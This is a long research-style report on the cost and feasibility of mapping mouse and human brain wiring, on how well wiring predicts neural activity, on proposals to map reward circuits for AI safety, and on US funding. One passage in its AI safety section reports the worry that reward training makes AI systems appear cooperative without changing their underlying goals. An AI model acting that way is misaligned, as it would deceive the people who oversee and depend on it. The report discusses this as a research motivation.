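The last two rows differ because a human brain has almost twice as much tissue per neuron as a mouse brain. The BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes the human brain as roughly 1,000 times larger than the mouse brain. That is close to the ratio of neurons (about 1,200) but less than half the ratio of volumes, so a budget based on 1,000 would be too low for any step whose cost depends on volume.

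A price per neuron is also misleading because four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum. If those neurons cost almost nothing to map, an average of $1 per neuron would allow about $5 for each of the others.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite Wellcome's estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. At 10 nm, each would have to record about 127 million voxels per second continuously, which is realistic for a multi-beam microscope. Advanced microscopes cost $0.5–10 million each, so 30,000 would cost $15–300 billion, and maintaining them for three to five years would cost a similar amount.

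The slices would be as hard to manage as the microscopes. There would be 3.3 billion of them, each 3 mm square and 40 nm thick. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 cutting machines could produce them in 11.4 years. If one slice in a thousand were lost, as in the best part of the mouse cortex sample, 3.3 million would be missing.

Moving the data would be easier than storing it. To finish in one year, the microscopes would together have to transmit about 600 terabits per second. Detectors at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, produce about 13 times as much before filtering, and the internal networks of some Google data centres carry more than 20 times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that bandwidth would not be a fundamental obstacle if the computers were next to the microscopes and the project compressed its data.

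The uncompressed images would fill about 15 per cent of the world's digital storage, which one forecast put at 16 zettabytes for 2025. Compression by a factor of 128 would shrink them to about 19 exabytes, which would fit on disks costing roughly $200 million. But the project would then depend on lossy compression that no one has tested on a whole brain.

### What gets worse with size

Chemicals spread through tissue by diffusion, which takes time proportional to the square of the distance. A human brain is about 13 times as wide as a mouse brain, so a stain would take about 180 times as long to reach the centre. Osmium, which takes days in a mouse brain, would take a year or more in a human brain.

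Researchers would therefore have to cut the brain before staining it. They could use existing staining recipes on blocks the size of a mouse brain, about 8 millimetres on a side. A human brain would yield about 2,400 such blocks. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that cutting tissue smoothly into slabs about a millimetre thick gets harder as brains get bigger.

Expansion requires even thinner pieces. The thickest slices tested with LICONN, the light-microscopy method used to trace mouse cortex, were 300 micrometres. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, 140 wide and 93 high, so cutting it from front to back would produce about 560 such slices. After 16-fold expansion, the largest would be soft sheets of gel more than 2 metres wide and nearly 1.5 metres high. Cutting the slices into smaller pieces before expansion would make them manageable, but axons would then cross more boundaries between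 pieces.

Those boundaries matter more in a large brain because the axons are longer. Consider axons that run straight through 10 centimetres of human brain instead of 1 centimetre of mouse brain. They cross ten times as many cuts, so each cut has to be ten times as reliable:

| Thickness of each piece | Cuts in 10 cm | Tolerable failures per cut, to lose at most 5% of axons |
|---|---|---|
| 40 nm (thin slice) | 2.5 million | 1 in 49 million |
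| 50 micrometres (thin slab) | 2,000 | 1 in 39,000 |
| 1 millimetre (slab) | 100 | 1 in 1,950 |
| 8 millimetres (mouse-sized block) | about 12 | 1 in 240 |

Tracing errors within each piece accumulate in the same way. PATHFINDER, the Google program that has traced mouse cortex most accurately, leaves about 0.8 errors per millimetre, or about 80 along a 10-centimetre axon. For 90 per cent of such axons to have no errors, the rate would have to fall about 750-fold, to roughly one error per metre. A mouse project would need a 75-fold reduction to meet the same standard for 1-centimetre axons.

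People could correct very few of the remaining errors. Spending ten seconds on each neuron in a human brain would take about 120,000 person-years, more than Wellcome's lower estimate for proofreading a whole mouse brain, and would cost $8.4 billion at $35 an hour. A human connectome therefore requires software that traces nearly every neuron without human help.

### Problems that more money would not solve

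Researchers preserve a mouse brain at the moment of death by pumping fixative through its blood vessels, which reach every part of the brain. With a human donor, they have to wait until doctors have declared death. Meanwhile, the cells run out of oxygen and begin to swell and break down, and clots can block the vessels. If the fixative has to soak in from the surface instead, it reaches the deepest regions last. Surgery provides fresher tissue, but only in small pieces. More microscopes would not recover membranes that had already broken down, so a whole brain preserved well enough for tracing would probably have to come from someone whose death was expected, with a team ready to start at once.

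Protein barcodes, the main tool E11 Bio is counting on to make mouse connectomes cheap, cannot be used in brains from human donors because they require viruses that add genes to neurons while the brain is alive. Delivering the genes is difficult even in animals, where one of the better viruses given through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. Twenty-five tags, each present or absent, would provide enough codes, since Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million of 80 billion neurons would share a code with a cell they form synapses with.

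Antibodies against proteins that neurons make naturally would still work in human tissue. Researchers have already imaged more than 20 proteins in one expanded mouse sample. Such labels could help rule out false connections between different cell types, but neighbouring neurons of the same type would look alike, so researchers would have to trace human axons mainly by shape, over the distances where small errors matter most.

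Viruses can deliver barcodes to living monkeys, as the Allen Institute plans to do in its project, but genetic tools are much more limited for monkeys than for mice. A laboratory can breed a new line of mice in months, while a macaque takes years to mature. A monkey's bigger brain also needs more injections to reach the same share of neurons.

Researchers would also have few monkeys to practice on. The team behind the mouse cortex sample operated on 31 mice to get one it wanted to map. Schons reports that a project on larval zebrafish made hundreds of attempts before it had one fish with both activity recordings and electron microscope images. Using that many macaques would be hard to justify ethically and hard to arrange. A monkey project would have to perfect its methods on mice first and then succeed with very few monkeys.

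**Individual differences.** Jain and Lichtman call measuring how much connectomes vary between individuals a key area for research. A map of one human brain could not show which features all people share and which reflect that person's age, health and experience. Schons expects even later human brains to cost tens of billions of dollars each to map, so comparing ten healthy brains with ten from patients would cost hundreds of billions. Small samples from many people are the only affordable way to study such differences for now, but they cannot reveal differences in long connections.

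A human map would also lack the matching activity recordings that make the mouse cortex sample so useful. In one study of eight people undergoing brain surgery, a high-density probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Light-based methods can record far more neurons, but they require genetic changes to the neurons and only reach the upper layers of the brain.

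### Estimates of cost and feasibility

In July 2024 Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics research, said on Google's blog that mapping a whole human brain at that time "might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years". His estimate fits the speed of electron microscopes. A billion dollars would buy 2,000 beam-deflection microscopes, with nothing left for proofreading, and they would need about 240 years to image the brain.

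| Source | Estimate for a human brain | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, in Google, 2024 | Billions of dollars and hundreds of years | Methods of 2024 |
| Collins and colleagues, 2024 | 34 years of imaging with $100 million of light-sheet microscopes | Expanding tissue 4.5-fold gives enough detail |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | 30,000 electron microscopes for a decade | Effective speeds of existing microscopes |
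| Schons, 2026 | About $100 billion for the first, tens of billions for later ones | Nearly automatic proofreading; 1,000 times the cost of a mouse |

The estimate of 34 years is too optimistic, because 4.5-fold expansion is probably not enough to trace the thinnest axons. With 16-fold expansion and LICONN's voxel size, the same microscopes would take about 67 years, if they could maintain their speed. Finishing the imaging in ten years would require about $670 million worth of microscopes. Collins and colleagues say that a human connectome by this route might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, but call this highly uncertain. They think electron microscopy is unlikely to produce one for a very long time, and recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone makes an enormous investment.

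Schons's $100 billion is a simple extrapolation from a first mouse brain at $100 million or somewhat more, at current prices for microscopes and storage. Multiplying the $100 million by the ratio of volumes instead would give $240 billion. Adding up the separate costs gives a similar order of magnitude:

| Step | Cost for a human brain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet microscopes | $0.7 billion | Ten years of imaging, one round |
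| Storage | $0.2–26 billion | One copy on disk, with or without 128-fold compression |
| Segmentation | $19–192 billion | E11 Bio's target for a mouse, scaled by volume |
| Proofreading | $8.4 billion | Ten seconds per neuron |
| Total | about $28–228 billion | Excludes staff, cutting, chemicals and buildings |

Computing is the largest item in both totals, even assuming that E11 Bio makes segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper than Wellcome expected. At Wellcome's price, segmentation alone would cost $1.9 trillion. Cheap light microscopes therefore do little to make mapping a human brain affordable unless software improves too.

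Those who think a human map is realistic expect costs to keep falling. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of one cent per neuron. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals, halving roughly every five years. At that rate, it would take about 35 years to fall to $1 and about 70 to reach one cent. The required drop is actually larger, since human neurons have much more wiring than those of flies and fish.

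Costs could also fall faster than this. Most of the recent improvement comes from software, and PATHFINDER's claimed 84-fold gain in proofreading speed would exceed 30 years of progress at the earlier rate if it held for whole brains. Schons expects a complete emulation of a human brain, including the map, to cost tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. That is less than the $100 billion that a map alone would cost at current equipment prices, so it already depends on large further savings. Schons adds that costs could easily be ten times higher, and doubts that AI will speed up every step, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be cut and stained.

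## What wiring alone predicts, and the case for AI safety

A connectome does not show when neurons fire or what effect their signals have. Researchers have tested, mostly in flies and worms, how much of this they can work out from the wiring. The results matter for AI safety because the main safety arguments for mapping brains assume that a map would help explain how a brain works.

### Simulating a fly brain

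*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons built from the FlyWire map. Each simulated neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when it reaches −45 millivolts. When it fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it contacts, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The group used software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others, and otherwise treated all neurons as identical.

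They took every setting from earlier research except the strength of a single synapse. They set that strength so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With these settings, about 160 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

The group compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91 per cent were correct. In the largest test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The simulation predicted that 11 types would lift it, and ten did, but it missed four others that also did. Most types have no effect, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87 per cent of the time in this test. The simulation was right 95 per cent of the time in this test and 84 per cent of the time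 on the other 58 predictions.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. The simulation predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would discourage feeding, except when the fly tasted strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. Researchers had previously thought these neurons attracted flies to mild salt. The simulation also correctly predicted that a group of neurons in the antennae would barely excite a neuron that triggers grooming, even though they make 78 synapses onto it. Counting only those synapses would have given the wrong prediction, apparently because inhibitory neurons cancel the direct signal.

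The simulation did worse with inhibitory neurons. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibition alone has no effect, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. The simulation also depends on molecular details. Glutamate can excite or inhibit fly neurons, and the group assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed that it excites instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the simulation, and the false positive rate in the light-activation test rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

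### Adding knowledge of the task

Knowing what a circuit does can make up for some of the details missing from its wiring map. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the pathways that detect motion. They knew the wiring but not how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage or the strength of its synapses, which left 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without any recordings from flies.

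The group trained 50 versions of the network. Together, the ten best correctly predicted whether neurons respond more to light or to dark for all 32 cell types where experiments had established the answer. These ten also identified the neurons that detect the direction of motion. When the group kept the real wiring but chose the unknown numbers at random, the network still predicted light and dark preferences well, but not which neurons detect direction.

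Even with training, the wiring allowed more than one solution. In some versions, a cell type called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion or had no preference. These groups' average errors on the motion task differed by only about 1 per cent. Recording from T4c in a living fly would be enough to rule out the wrong versions and settle how two of its input types behave.

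This method requires researchers to know the task already. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) instead used the wiring to propose a task. It predicted that six cell types in the same part of the fly's brain detect the orientation of edges, but left testing to later experiments.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

The most direct comparison of wiring and activity comes from *C. elegans*. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) modified worms so that light could activate any chosen neuron while a microscope recorded the others. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds in 113 worms and measured responses in 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs passed their strict test for a reliable connection.

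The group then simulated the same experiment using the worm's wiring. Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to respond more strongly, but overall, the simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair. Adjusting the strength and sign of each connection to fit the measurements improved the match, but it remained poor.

One reason is that some signals bypass synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that diffuse through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. In 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this release, the signals matched the wiring somewhat better. Fifty-three pairs of neurons communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants, and some of these signals arrived in less than a second.

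The mismatch may be smaller in other animals. Neuropeptides can spread quickly through a worm's tiny head, but in mammals they may act more slowly or over a smaller share of the brain. The worms were also immobilised, and their genetic changes made them sluggish. Some of the mismatch may come from the simulation's assumptions about how neurons respond.

The fly and worm results are compatible because the two studies tested different things. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested yes-or-no predictions in two fly circuits with well-known inputs and outputs, and did not expect the firing rates they predicted to be accurate. Randi and colleagues tested the size of responses across most of the worm's head, which is much harder to predict.

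Newer models are tested against these measurements as well as the wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) repeats the stimulation experiment in simulated neurons that control crawling. Without stimulation, the simulated network settles into a state that favours forward movement, as earlier research had found in the worm. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) concludes from the fly's wiring that activity mostly stays within small, independent groups of neurons. Confirming this would require stimulation experiments.

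### What the mouse sample adds

In the mouse cortex sample, excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, examined this pattern in 148 neurons with proofread axons and 4,811 of the neurons they contact. The group measured how similarly two neurons respond using a neural network trained on the mouse's recorded activity, which let them test far more video clips than they could show the mouse.

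Neurons that respond similarly might connect simply because they are close together. The group therefore compared each neuron's partners with unconnected neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon. The partners were still more similar to the neuron in the kind of image they responded to, but not in where the image appeared in the mouse's field of view. Connected pairs that responded more similarly also tended to have larger synapses.

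This statistical rule comes from a single mouse. Researchers who already knew what some neurons respond to could use it to better guess what those neurons' partners respond to, but the rule would not tell them what any neuron does from the wiring alone.

### What electron microscopy leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. Recording activity can fill some of the gaps, but in large brains researchers can record only a small share of the neurons. Electron microscope images contain little or no information about several things that a simulation may need:

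| Missing information | Why it matters | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Receptor types | One transmitter can excite some cells and inhibit others | Antibody labels in expanded tissue |
| Neuropeptides and their receptors | They carry signals between neurons that share no synapse | Labels, gene activity and stimulation experiments |
| Effects of neuromodulators, such as dopamine | They change how a circuit responds, for example when an animal is hungry | Recordings in different states |
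| Many gap junctions | Without them, a simulation lacks some direct connections | Labels for the proteins that form them |
| Ion channels | They determine how readily a neuron fires | Labels and recordings from single cells |
| Learning rules | They determine how experience changes synapses | Repeated measurements in living tissue |

Learning rules are especially hard to obtain, because a map captures each synapse at only one moment.

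### Reward circuits as a model for AI

Developers train AI systems partly by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them to earn higher scores. Marblestone and Payne worry that this shapes how a system acts without changing its underlying goals, much as a person without empathy can learn to appear kind. Mammals also learn from rewards, but structures deep in their brains produce several reward signals, which sometimes compete. These signals encourage bonding, parenting and play, and help restrain other impulses.

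Marblestone and Payne hope a map of these circuits would give AI designers a working example of a motivational system that produces mostly cooperative behaviour. The cortex samples mapped so far do not include the structures involved. Marblestone and Payne chose the four species in their five-brain proposal for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, for example, while naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. Circuits shared by all four species might be general solutions, and differences might help explain each species' behaviour.

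Five brains would be too few to establish what causes those differences. With a single vole, researchers could not tell which features belong to the species and which to that animal. Voles and mice also differ in many ways besides pair bonding. If the important difference were in receptors rather than wiring, the map would show it only if the project had labelled those receptors. The project plans to label major neurotransmitters, cell types and reward circuits, but its published milestones do not include recording or stimulating neurons in living animals.

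*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, whose authors include Marblestone and Payne, describes a wider programme of eight approaches, including copying the robustness of animal vision, training AI on brain recordings, and using neuroscience methods to examine AI systems. Only the summary of one approach, building detailed brain simulations, lists connectomes.

Inferring the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces, is the approach closest to the reward-circuit argument. The listed methods are training artificial networks on tasks, working out goals from behaviour, and comparing species. A connectome could help, but researchers can also study biological rewards without one.

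One objection to the programme is that humans are poor models for safe AI, since they wage wars and favour their own groups. In response, the programme would copy only selected traits, such as the ability to cooperate. Doing this with reward circuits would require knowing which parts produce cooperation and which produce aggression, and whether the useful parts work without the others.

### Emulated people and the case against them

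A more ambitious hope is to emulate people. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only matches the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but would probably produce a made-up answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary did not mention. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

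Some supporters suggest that emulations of trusted people could do important work during the transition to advanced AI, when people may not be able to trust AI systems. Others propose gradually enhancing an emulation into a superintelligence that keeps human values, or studying an emulation as a working example of those values.

A detailed memo from 2026 argues against funding emulation for these purposes. Its author expects human-level AI to arrive well before the first human emulation. Even with help from such AI, developing an emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year, because scanning and testing are physical processes.

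Accuracy is another problem. The author thinks researchers can probably model how neurons respond over seconds, but not yet how they change over hours and days. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep affect those slower changes. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might gradually come to think like someone drunk or mentally ill, and would then be no more trustworthy than an AI.

Emulations would also be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 high-end AI chips for each emulated person, at $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The estimate may be too low, since the memo's minimum of 3 petabytes of synapse data would fill 37,500 of these chips. Chips with more memory would reduce that number. Most of the detailed calculations are in appendices written largely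 by an AI model, so they deserve some caution.

The author sees the best case for emulation in a world that has paused AI development because of its dangers. Funding emulation research now would then matter only if it made emulations available just before the pause collapsed. If the pause has a constant chance h of ending each month, emulations take T months to build, and early funding saves Δ months, the chance that the funding makes the difference is

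e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ))

The author estimates that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 of 12 months, or about nine days. The formula then gives its highest value, 0.9 per cent, when the pause is expected to last about a year. The memo uses a lower figure to allow for less favourable timing.

| Factor | Memo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that the saved time makes the difference | 0.3% |
| Chance that emulations are useful and the world agrees to a pause | 1% |
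| Reduction in existential risk if emulations arrive in time | 10 percentage points |
| Reduction in risk from $100 million | 3 in a million |

The author concludes that $10 million might be worth spending but $1 billion would not. The last two probabilities are guesses, and raising either tenfold would make the investment ten times as valuable. The estimate assumes that funding stays modest, and it counts only benefits during the transition to advanced AI, not longer-term reasons to build emulations.

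### How far the criticism applies to reward circuits

The reward-circuit argument does not require anyone to run a copy of a brain, so the computing cost of emulations does not affect it. It also does not require mapping a human brain or reproducing a particular person's memories and personality. The memo accepts that research on reward circuits could yield useful findings long before anyone completes an emulation.

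The memo's objection about values applies only in part. It holds that language models already know a great deal about human values from text, so an emulated person would add little. But Marblestone and Payne want to know how to make a system act on such values, and a system could describe them accurately without being motivated by them.

The objection about timing still applies. Researchers would have to finish the map and understand it, and AI developers would have to test and adopt what was learned, before those developers settled on other methods. Research on AI systems themselves competes for the same money and can produce results sooner, because developers can inspect and change an artificial network directly.

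The memo's cost-effectiveness estimate does not apply directly to the $150 million five-brain project, because it counts only the benefit of getting emulations earlier during a pause. But to match the return the memo gives for a $10 million investment, the project would have to reduce existential risk by about 2 in 100,000. Suppose a reward design based on brain circuits would reduce the risk by one percentage point if developers adopted it. The project would then need only about a 1 in 440 chance of producing such a design in time. That is a low requirement, but no experiment so far shows whether the project would meet it.

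The research also risks speeding up AI. The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Knowledge of reward circuits could have a larger effect because it is directly relevant to training AI systems, and developers could use it to make those systems more capable without making them safer.

### What a map of the hypothalamus would leave open

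The hypothalamus, deep in the brain, regulates hunger, body temperature and many social behaviours, including mating and parenting. A complete map of a mouse's hypothalamus would show which neurons its cells connect to, but the hypothalamus also responds to signals that travel through the blood. Obesity drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1, for example, act on it. Researchers would still have to find out which cells detect each hormone or neuropeptide and how those cells respond.

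They would also have to learn what the outgoing signals do. In the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region important for reward, Randi and colleagues note that some neurons release two or more of dopamine, glutamate and GABA. Glutamate usually excites neurons in mammals, while GABA usually inhibits them. Counting synapses would not be enough to determine the combined effect.

The wiring does not show which signals are rewards, either. One neuron might make a mouse retrieve a pup immediately, while another strengthens synapses so that the mouse is more likely to do so again. To tell them apart, researchers would have to activate each type of neuron and see whether the mouse's later behaviour changes. They would also need to find out how an inborn circuit recognises a pup or a companion when much of an animal's knowledge of others comes from experience. AI designers would face a similar problem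 in linking a reward for cooperation to concepts the system has learned.

Training a model on a known task, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for vision, would be difficult here. Engineers can score how well a network detects motion, but they have no comparable score for being a good parent or companion. Much of the aim of mapping reward circuits for AI safety is to work out such a score.

A map could still save years of searching. In the fly, the simulation narrowed 127,400 neurons to 47 that it predicted would respond to sugar and be able to trigger feeding. It predicted that 14 of these were also necessary for feeding. A map of the mouse hypothalamus and its main connections could provide a similar shortlist for stimulation experiments. Researchers could then build any reward mechanism they found into small artificial agents and check whether the agents cooperate in situations outside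 their training.

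## Who pays, and for what

No funder appears to have committed the money for a complete mouse connectome. Governments, charities and companies pay for parts of the work, such as microscopes, staining methods, software and maps of small blocks. Much of the American money comes from the BRAIN Initiative, a neuroscience programme that began in 2013. The NIH runs the largest part of it.

### The BRAIN Initiative's budget

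The NIH programme has two sources of money. Ten NIH institutes contribute from their own budgets, and this is called the base. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added sums that Congress fixed in advance for each fiscal year from 2017 to 2026. (A US fiscal year starts on 1 October of the year before.)

The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains why the initiative's total budget later fell sharply. In 2023, its funding from the 21st Century Cures Act rose by $298 million, and Congress cut its base funding by $238 million. When the Cures Act funding shrank again, Congress left the base funding unchanged.

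| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027, if the base stays the same | 234 | 0 | 234 |

The 2026 total comes from the Society for Neuroscience's notice *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Most of that year's increase was Cures money, which has now ended. Before a congressional briefing in April 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for the BRAIN Initiative in 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. That would return the initiative's base funding to its 2022 level.

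The bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved in June 2026 would probably leave most of the gap unfilled. It contains no direct Cures money, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies*. The institutes could make up the loss from their general budgets, but these would hardly grow. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows an increase for only one of the ten, the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), which would get another $62 million. Even if NINDS spent all of it on BRAIN, the programme's total would reach only about $296 million.

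The bill is not final. The committee rejected the President's request to cut the whole NIH budget by more than 10 per cent, and COSSA expected the fiscal year to begin under a temporary funding measure.

### What BRAIN CONNECTS pays for

The NIH programme BRAIN CONNECTS funds the two projects that aim to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. In September 2023 NINDS announced 11 grants to teams at more than 40 institutions, projected to total $150 million over five years. That is $30 million a year, or 7 per cent of BRAIN's 2026 budget. If the budget falls to its base funding alone, the share will rise to 13 per cent.

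Five of the grants, less than half, are for electron microscopy of the mouse brain. In one of these, PatchLink, the Allen Institute is matching the shapes, electrical properties and gene activity of neurons so that researchers can recognise cell types in a wiring map. Three other grants are for tracing neurons with genetic barcodes, and another three are for imaging human and monkey brains by methods such as MRI and X-rays.

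In the call for applications, which NJIT (the New Jersey Institute of Technology) reproduces, mouse teams were asked to demonstrate that their methods could find synaptic connections between individual cells, both nearby and far apart. They did not have to promise to map a whole brain. Teams studying humans and monkeys were asked only for connections between brain regions.

The money is spread widely. The Allen Institute leads three projects. Four of the grants went partly or wholly to McGovern Institute researchers, according to the institute's *BRAIN CONNECTS supports research projects aimed at mapping the brain's connections* (2023). Johns Hopkins APL, an applied physics laboratory, works on two projects. The University of Minnesota has a centre for mesoscale maps, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Funded Awards*.

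Harvard's centre, which leads the hippocampus project, received $3.34 million in fiscal year 2024, according to the NIH record. At that rate, it would receive $16.7 million over five years. By Wellcome's lower estimate, proofreading the centre's 10 cubic millimetres of tissue would cost about $120 million, seven times as much. The centre can therefore complete a fully proofread map only if its software removes most of that work.

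NIH called the 2023 grants an "initial round". It has since given the Allen Institute $4.7 million to coordinate the programme from January 2025 to December 2029, according to HigherGov, a database of government awards. No second round of mapping grants is known. The NIH BRAIN Initiative lists a sustainable future for BRAIN CONNECTS among its priorities, but has not committed to its size. A separate plan, NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative*, would merge several programmes for developing research tools. It covers tools for mapping circuits but does not mention a whole-brain map.

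### Wellcome, Google and the new imaging centre in Vermont

In its 2023 report, Wellcome recommended investing in particular technologies first, to make the cost and duration of a mouse project less uncertain, but it did not commit money to the project itself. Wellcome later helped pay for the map of the male fly, together with the UK's Medical Research Council and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that runs Janelia, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. It is unclear how much Wellcome has spent on methods for the mouse.

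Google contributes mostly through its own researchers and computers. Google Research helped lead the male fly project and works with the Harvard centre at its own expense. Its spending on this work isn't clear, so the published grants understate the resources going into mouse mapping by an unknown amount.

In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds basic research, awarded $19 million over five years to the University of Vermont and the University of California San Diego. It was the year's largest new award known to involve connectomics. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) describes the project as a shared imaging centre for scientists from many fields. The centre's four pilot projects include one on the eye cells of sharks and other animals, and one on single-celled organisms called protists.

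Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images behind FlyWire, leads the centre. In 2020, he was among the neuroscientists who called for a mouse connectome. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), he now prefers to image smaller samples for researchers who lack the equipment, rather than look for another "Mount Everest" to map.

The UK, the EU, China and Japan are not known to have made a comparable commitment in 2026 to a complete mouse connectome. The Japanese and Chinese-led primate programmes are paying for maps of regions and long axons.

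### E11 Bio and the focused research organisation

E11 Bio is a focused research organisation (FRO), a non-profit set up for a limited time to build one scientific tool or dataset. An FRO hires scientists and engineers full-time, as a start-up would, and gives away what it makes. It then closes or finds other funding. Convergent Research, which set up E11 Bio, developed the FRO model.

Payne describes E11 Bio as funded by philanthropy, but it is unclear how much it has raised. In December 2024 the roadmap credited 16 people on E11 Bio's team. E11 Bio was also looking for partners to provide microscopes, computing, storage and automation, which suggests that it did not have enough of these to map a whole brain alone.

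So far, E11 Bio's record supports the first half of the argument for FROs. A small team developed protein barcodes, tested them in a mouse brain and released its data and software within a few years. But the published sample is only 0.01 cubic millimetres, so E11 Bio has not yet shown that an FRO can run a large imaging operation.

### The proposal for five brains

Marblestone and Payne want a second FRO, the Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, to carry out their $150 million five-brain project, which includes $50 million for equipment. Under their plan, Congress would pay for it by increasing NSF's budget by $30 million a year for five years.

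They chose NSF partly because the Cures Act gave long-term money only to the NIH part of the BRAIN Initiative. NSF could also use Other Transaction Authority, a legal power that allows more flexible agreements than ordinary grants.

| Year | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Install microscopes, test sample preparation and release images of about 10 mm³ |
| 2 | Complete a segmented map of a male mouse brain, with major neurotransmitters and cell types labelled |
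| 3 | Label reward circuits and release an online viewer for AI laboratories and others |
| 4 | Add three more species and hold a public event to search the maps for shared circuits |
| 5 | Finish the datasets, open the facility to outside users at cost and plan further work with other agencies |

The table gives no date for the female mouse because the proposal doesn't either.

The schedule is very ambitious. The first year's images would cover 1,000 times the volume of E11 Bio's pilot, and the second year's would cover about 50 times the volume of the first's. At the speed measured for LICONN, imaging a whole mouse brain in one year would take about 385 microscopes. At $300,000 each, these would cost $115 million, more than twice the equipment budget.

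Faster light-sheet microscopes could make the plan affordable. If they reached their full speed in tissue expanded 16-fold, which is still unproven, nine could complete one round of imaging. Reading barcodes in 12 rounds, as in the pilot, would take about 108 microscopes and cost $32 million. That would leave $18 million for robots and storage.

The yearly payments also don't match when the FRO would need the money. The FRO would need most of its $50 million of equipment at the start, when it would have only $30 million for everything, including salaries. Congress would have to pay more in the early years, or the FRO would have to lease equipment or buy it later.

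It is unclear whether Congress or NSF has considered the proposal. It would take only about 0.3 per cent of the $8.8 billion in NSF's 2026 spending bill. But FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that the bill reduced NSF's budget from $9.1 billion, and that the administration had asked for a 57 per cent cut. A new programme would therefore probably have to compete with existing ones. NSF's award to Vermont shows that it will pay for shared imaging equipment, but the award is $3.8 million a year, about an eighth of what Marblestone and Payne want.

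### How the money compares with the estimates

Whether current spending is close to the cost of a mouse connectome depends almost entirely on which estimate is right. The next table compares several sums with Payne's target of about $100 million and the lower end of Wellcome's estimate, about $8.1 billion.

| Money | Amount | Share of $100 million | Share of $8.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF imaging centre, five years | $19 million | 19% | 0.2% |
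| Five CONNECTS grants for mouse electron microscopy, five years | about $68 million | 68% | 0.8% |
| All of BRAIN CONNECTS, five years | $150 million | 150% | 1.9% |
| Whole BRAIN Initiative, 2026 | $429 million | 429% | 5.3% |

The $68 million is an estimate based on all 11 CONNECTS grants being the same size. All of these sums are already funding other work, so none is available for mapping a whole mouse brain.

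NIH has already committed more to BRAIN CONNECTS than Payne estimates a mouse connectome would cost. Wellcome's estimate is much higher, equal to about 35 years of the entire BRAIN base budget. A project at that price would need a new national or international programme.

### Why no one has paid for a whole brain

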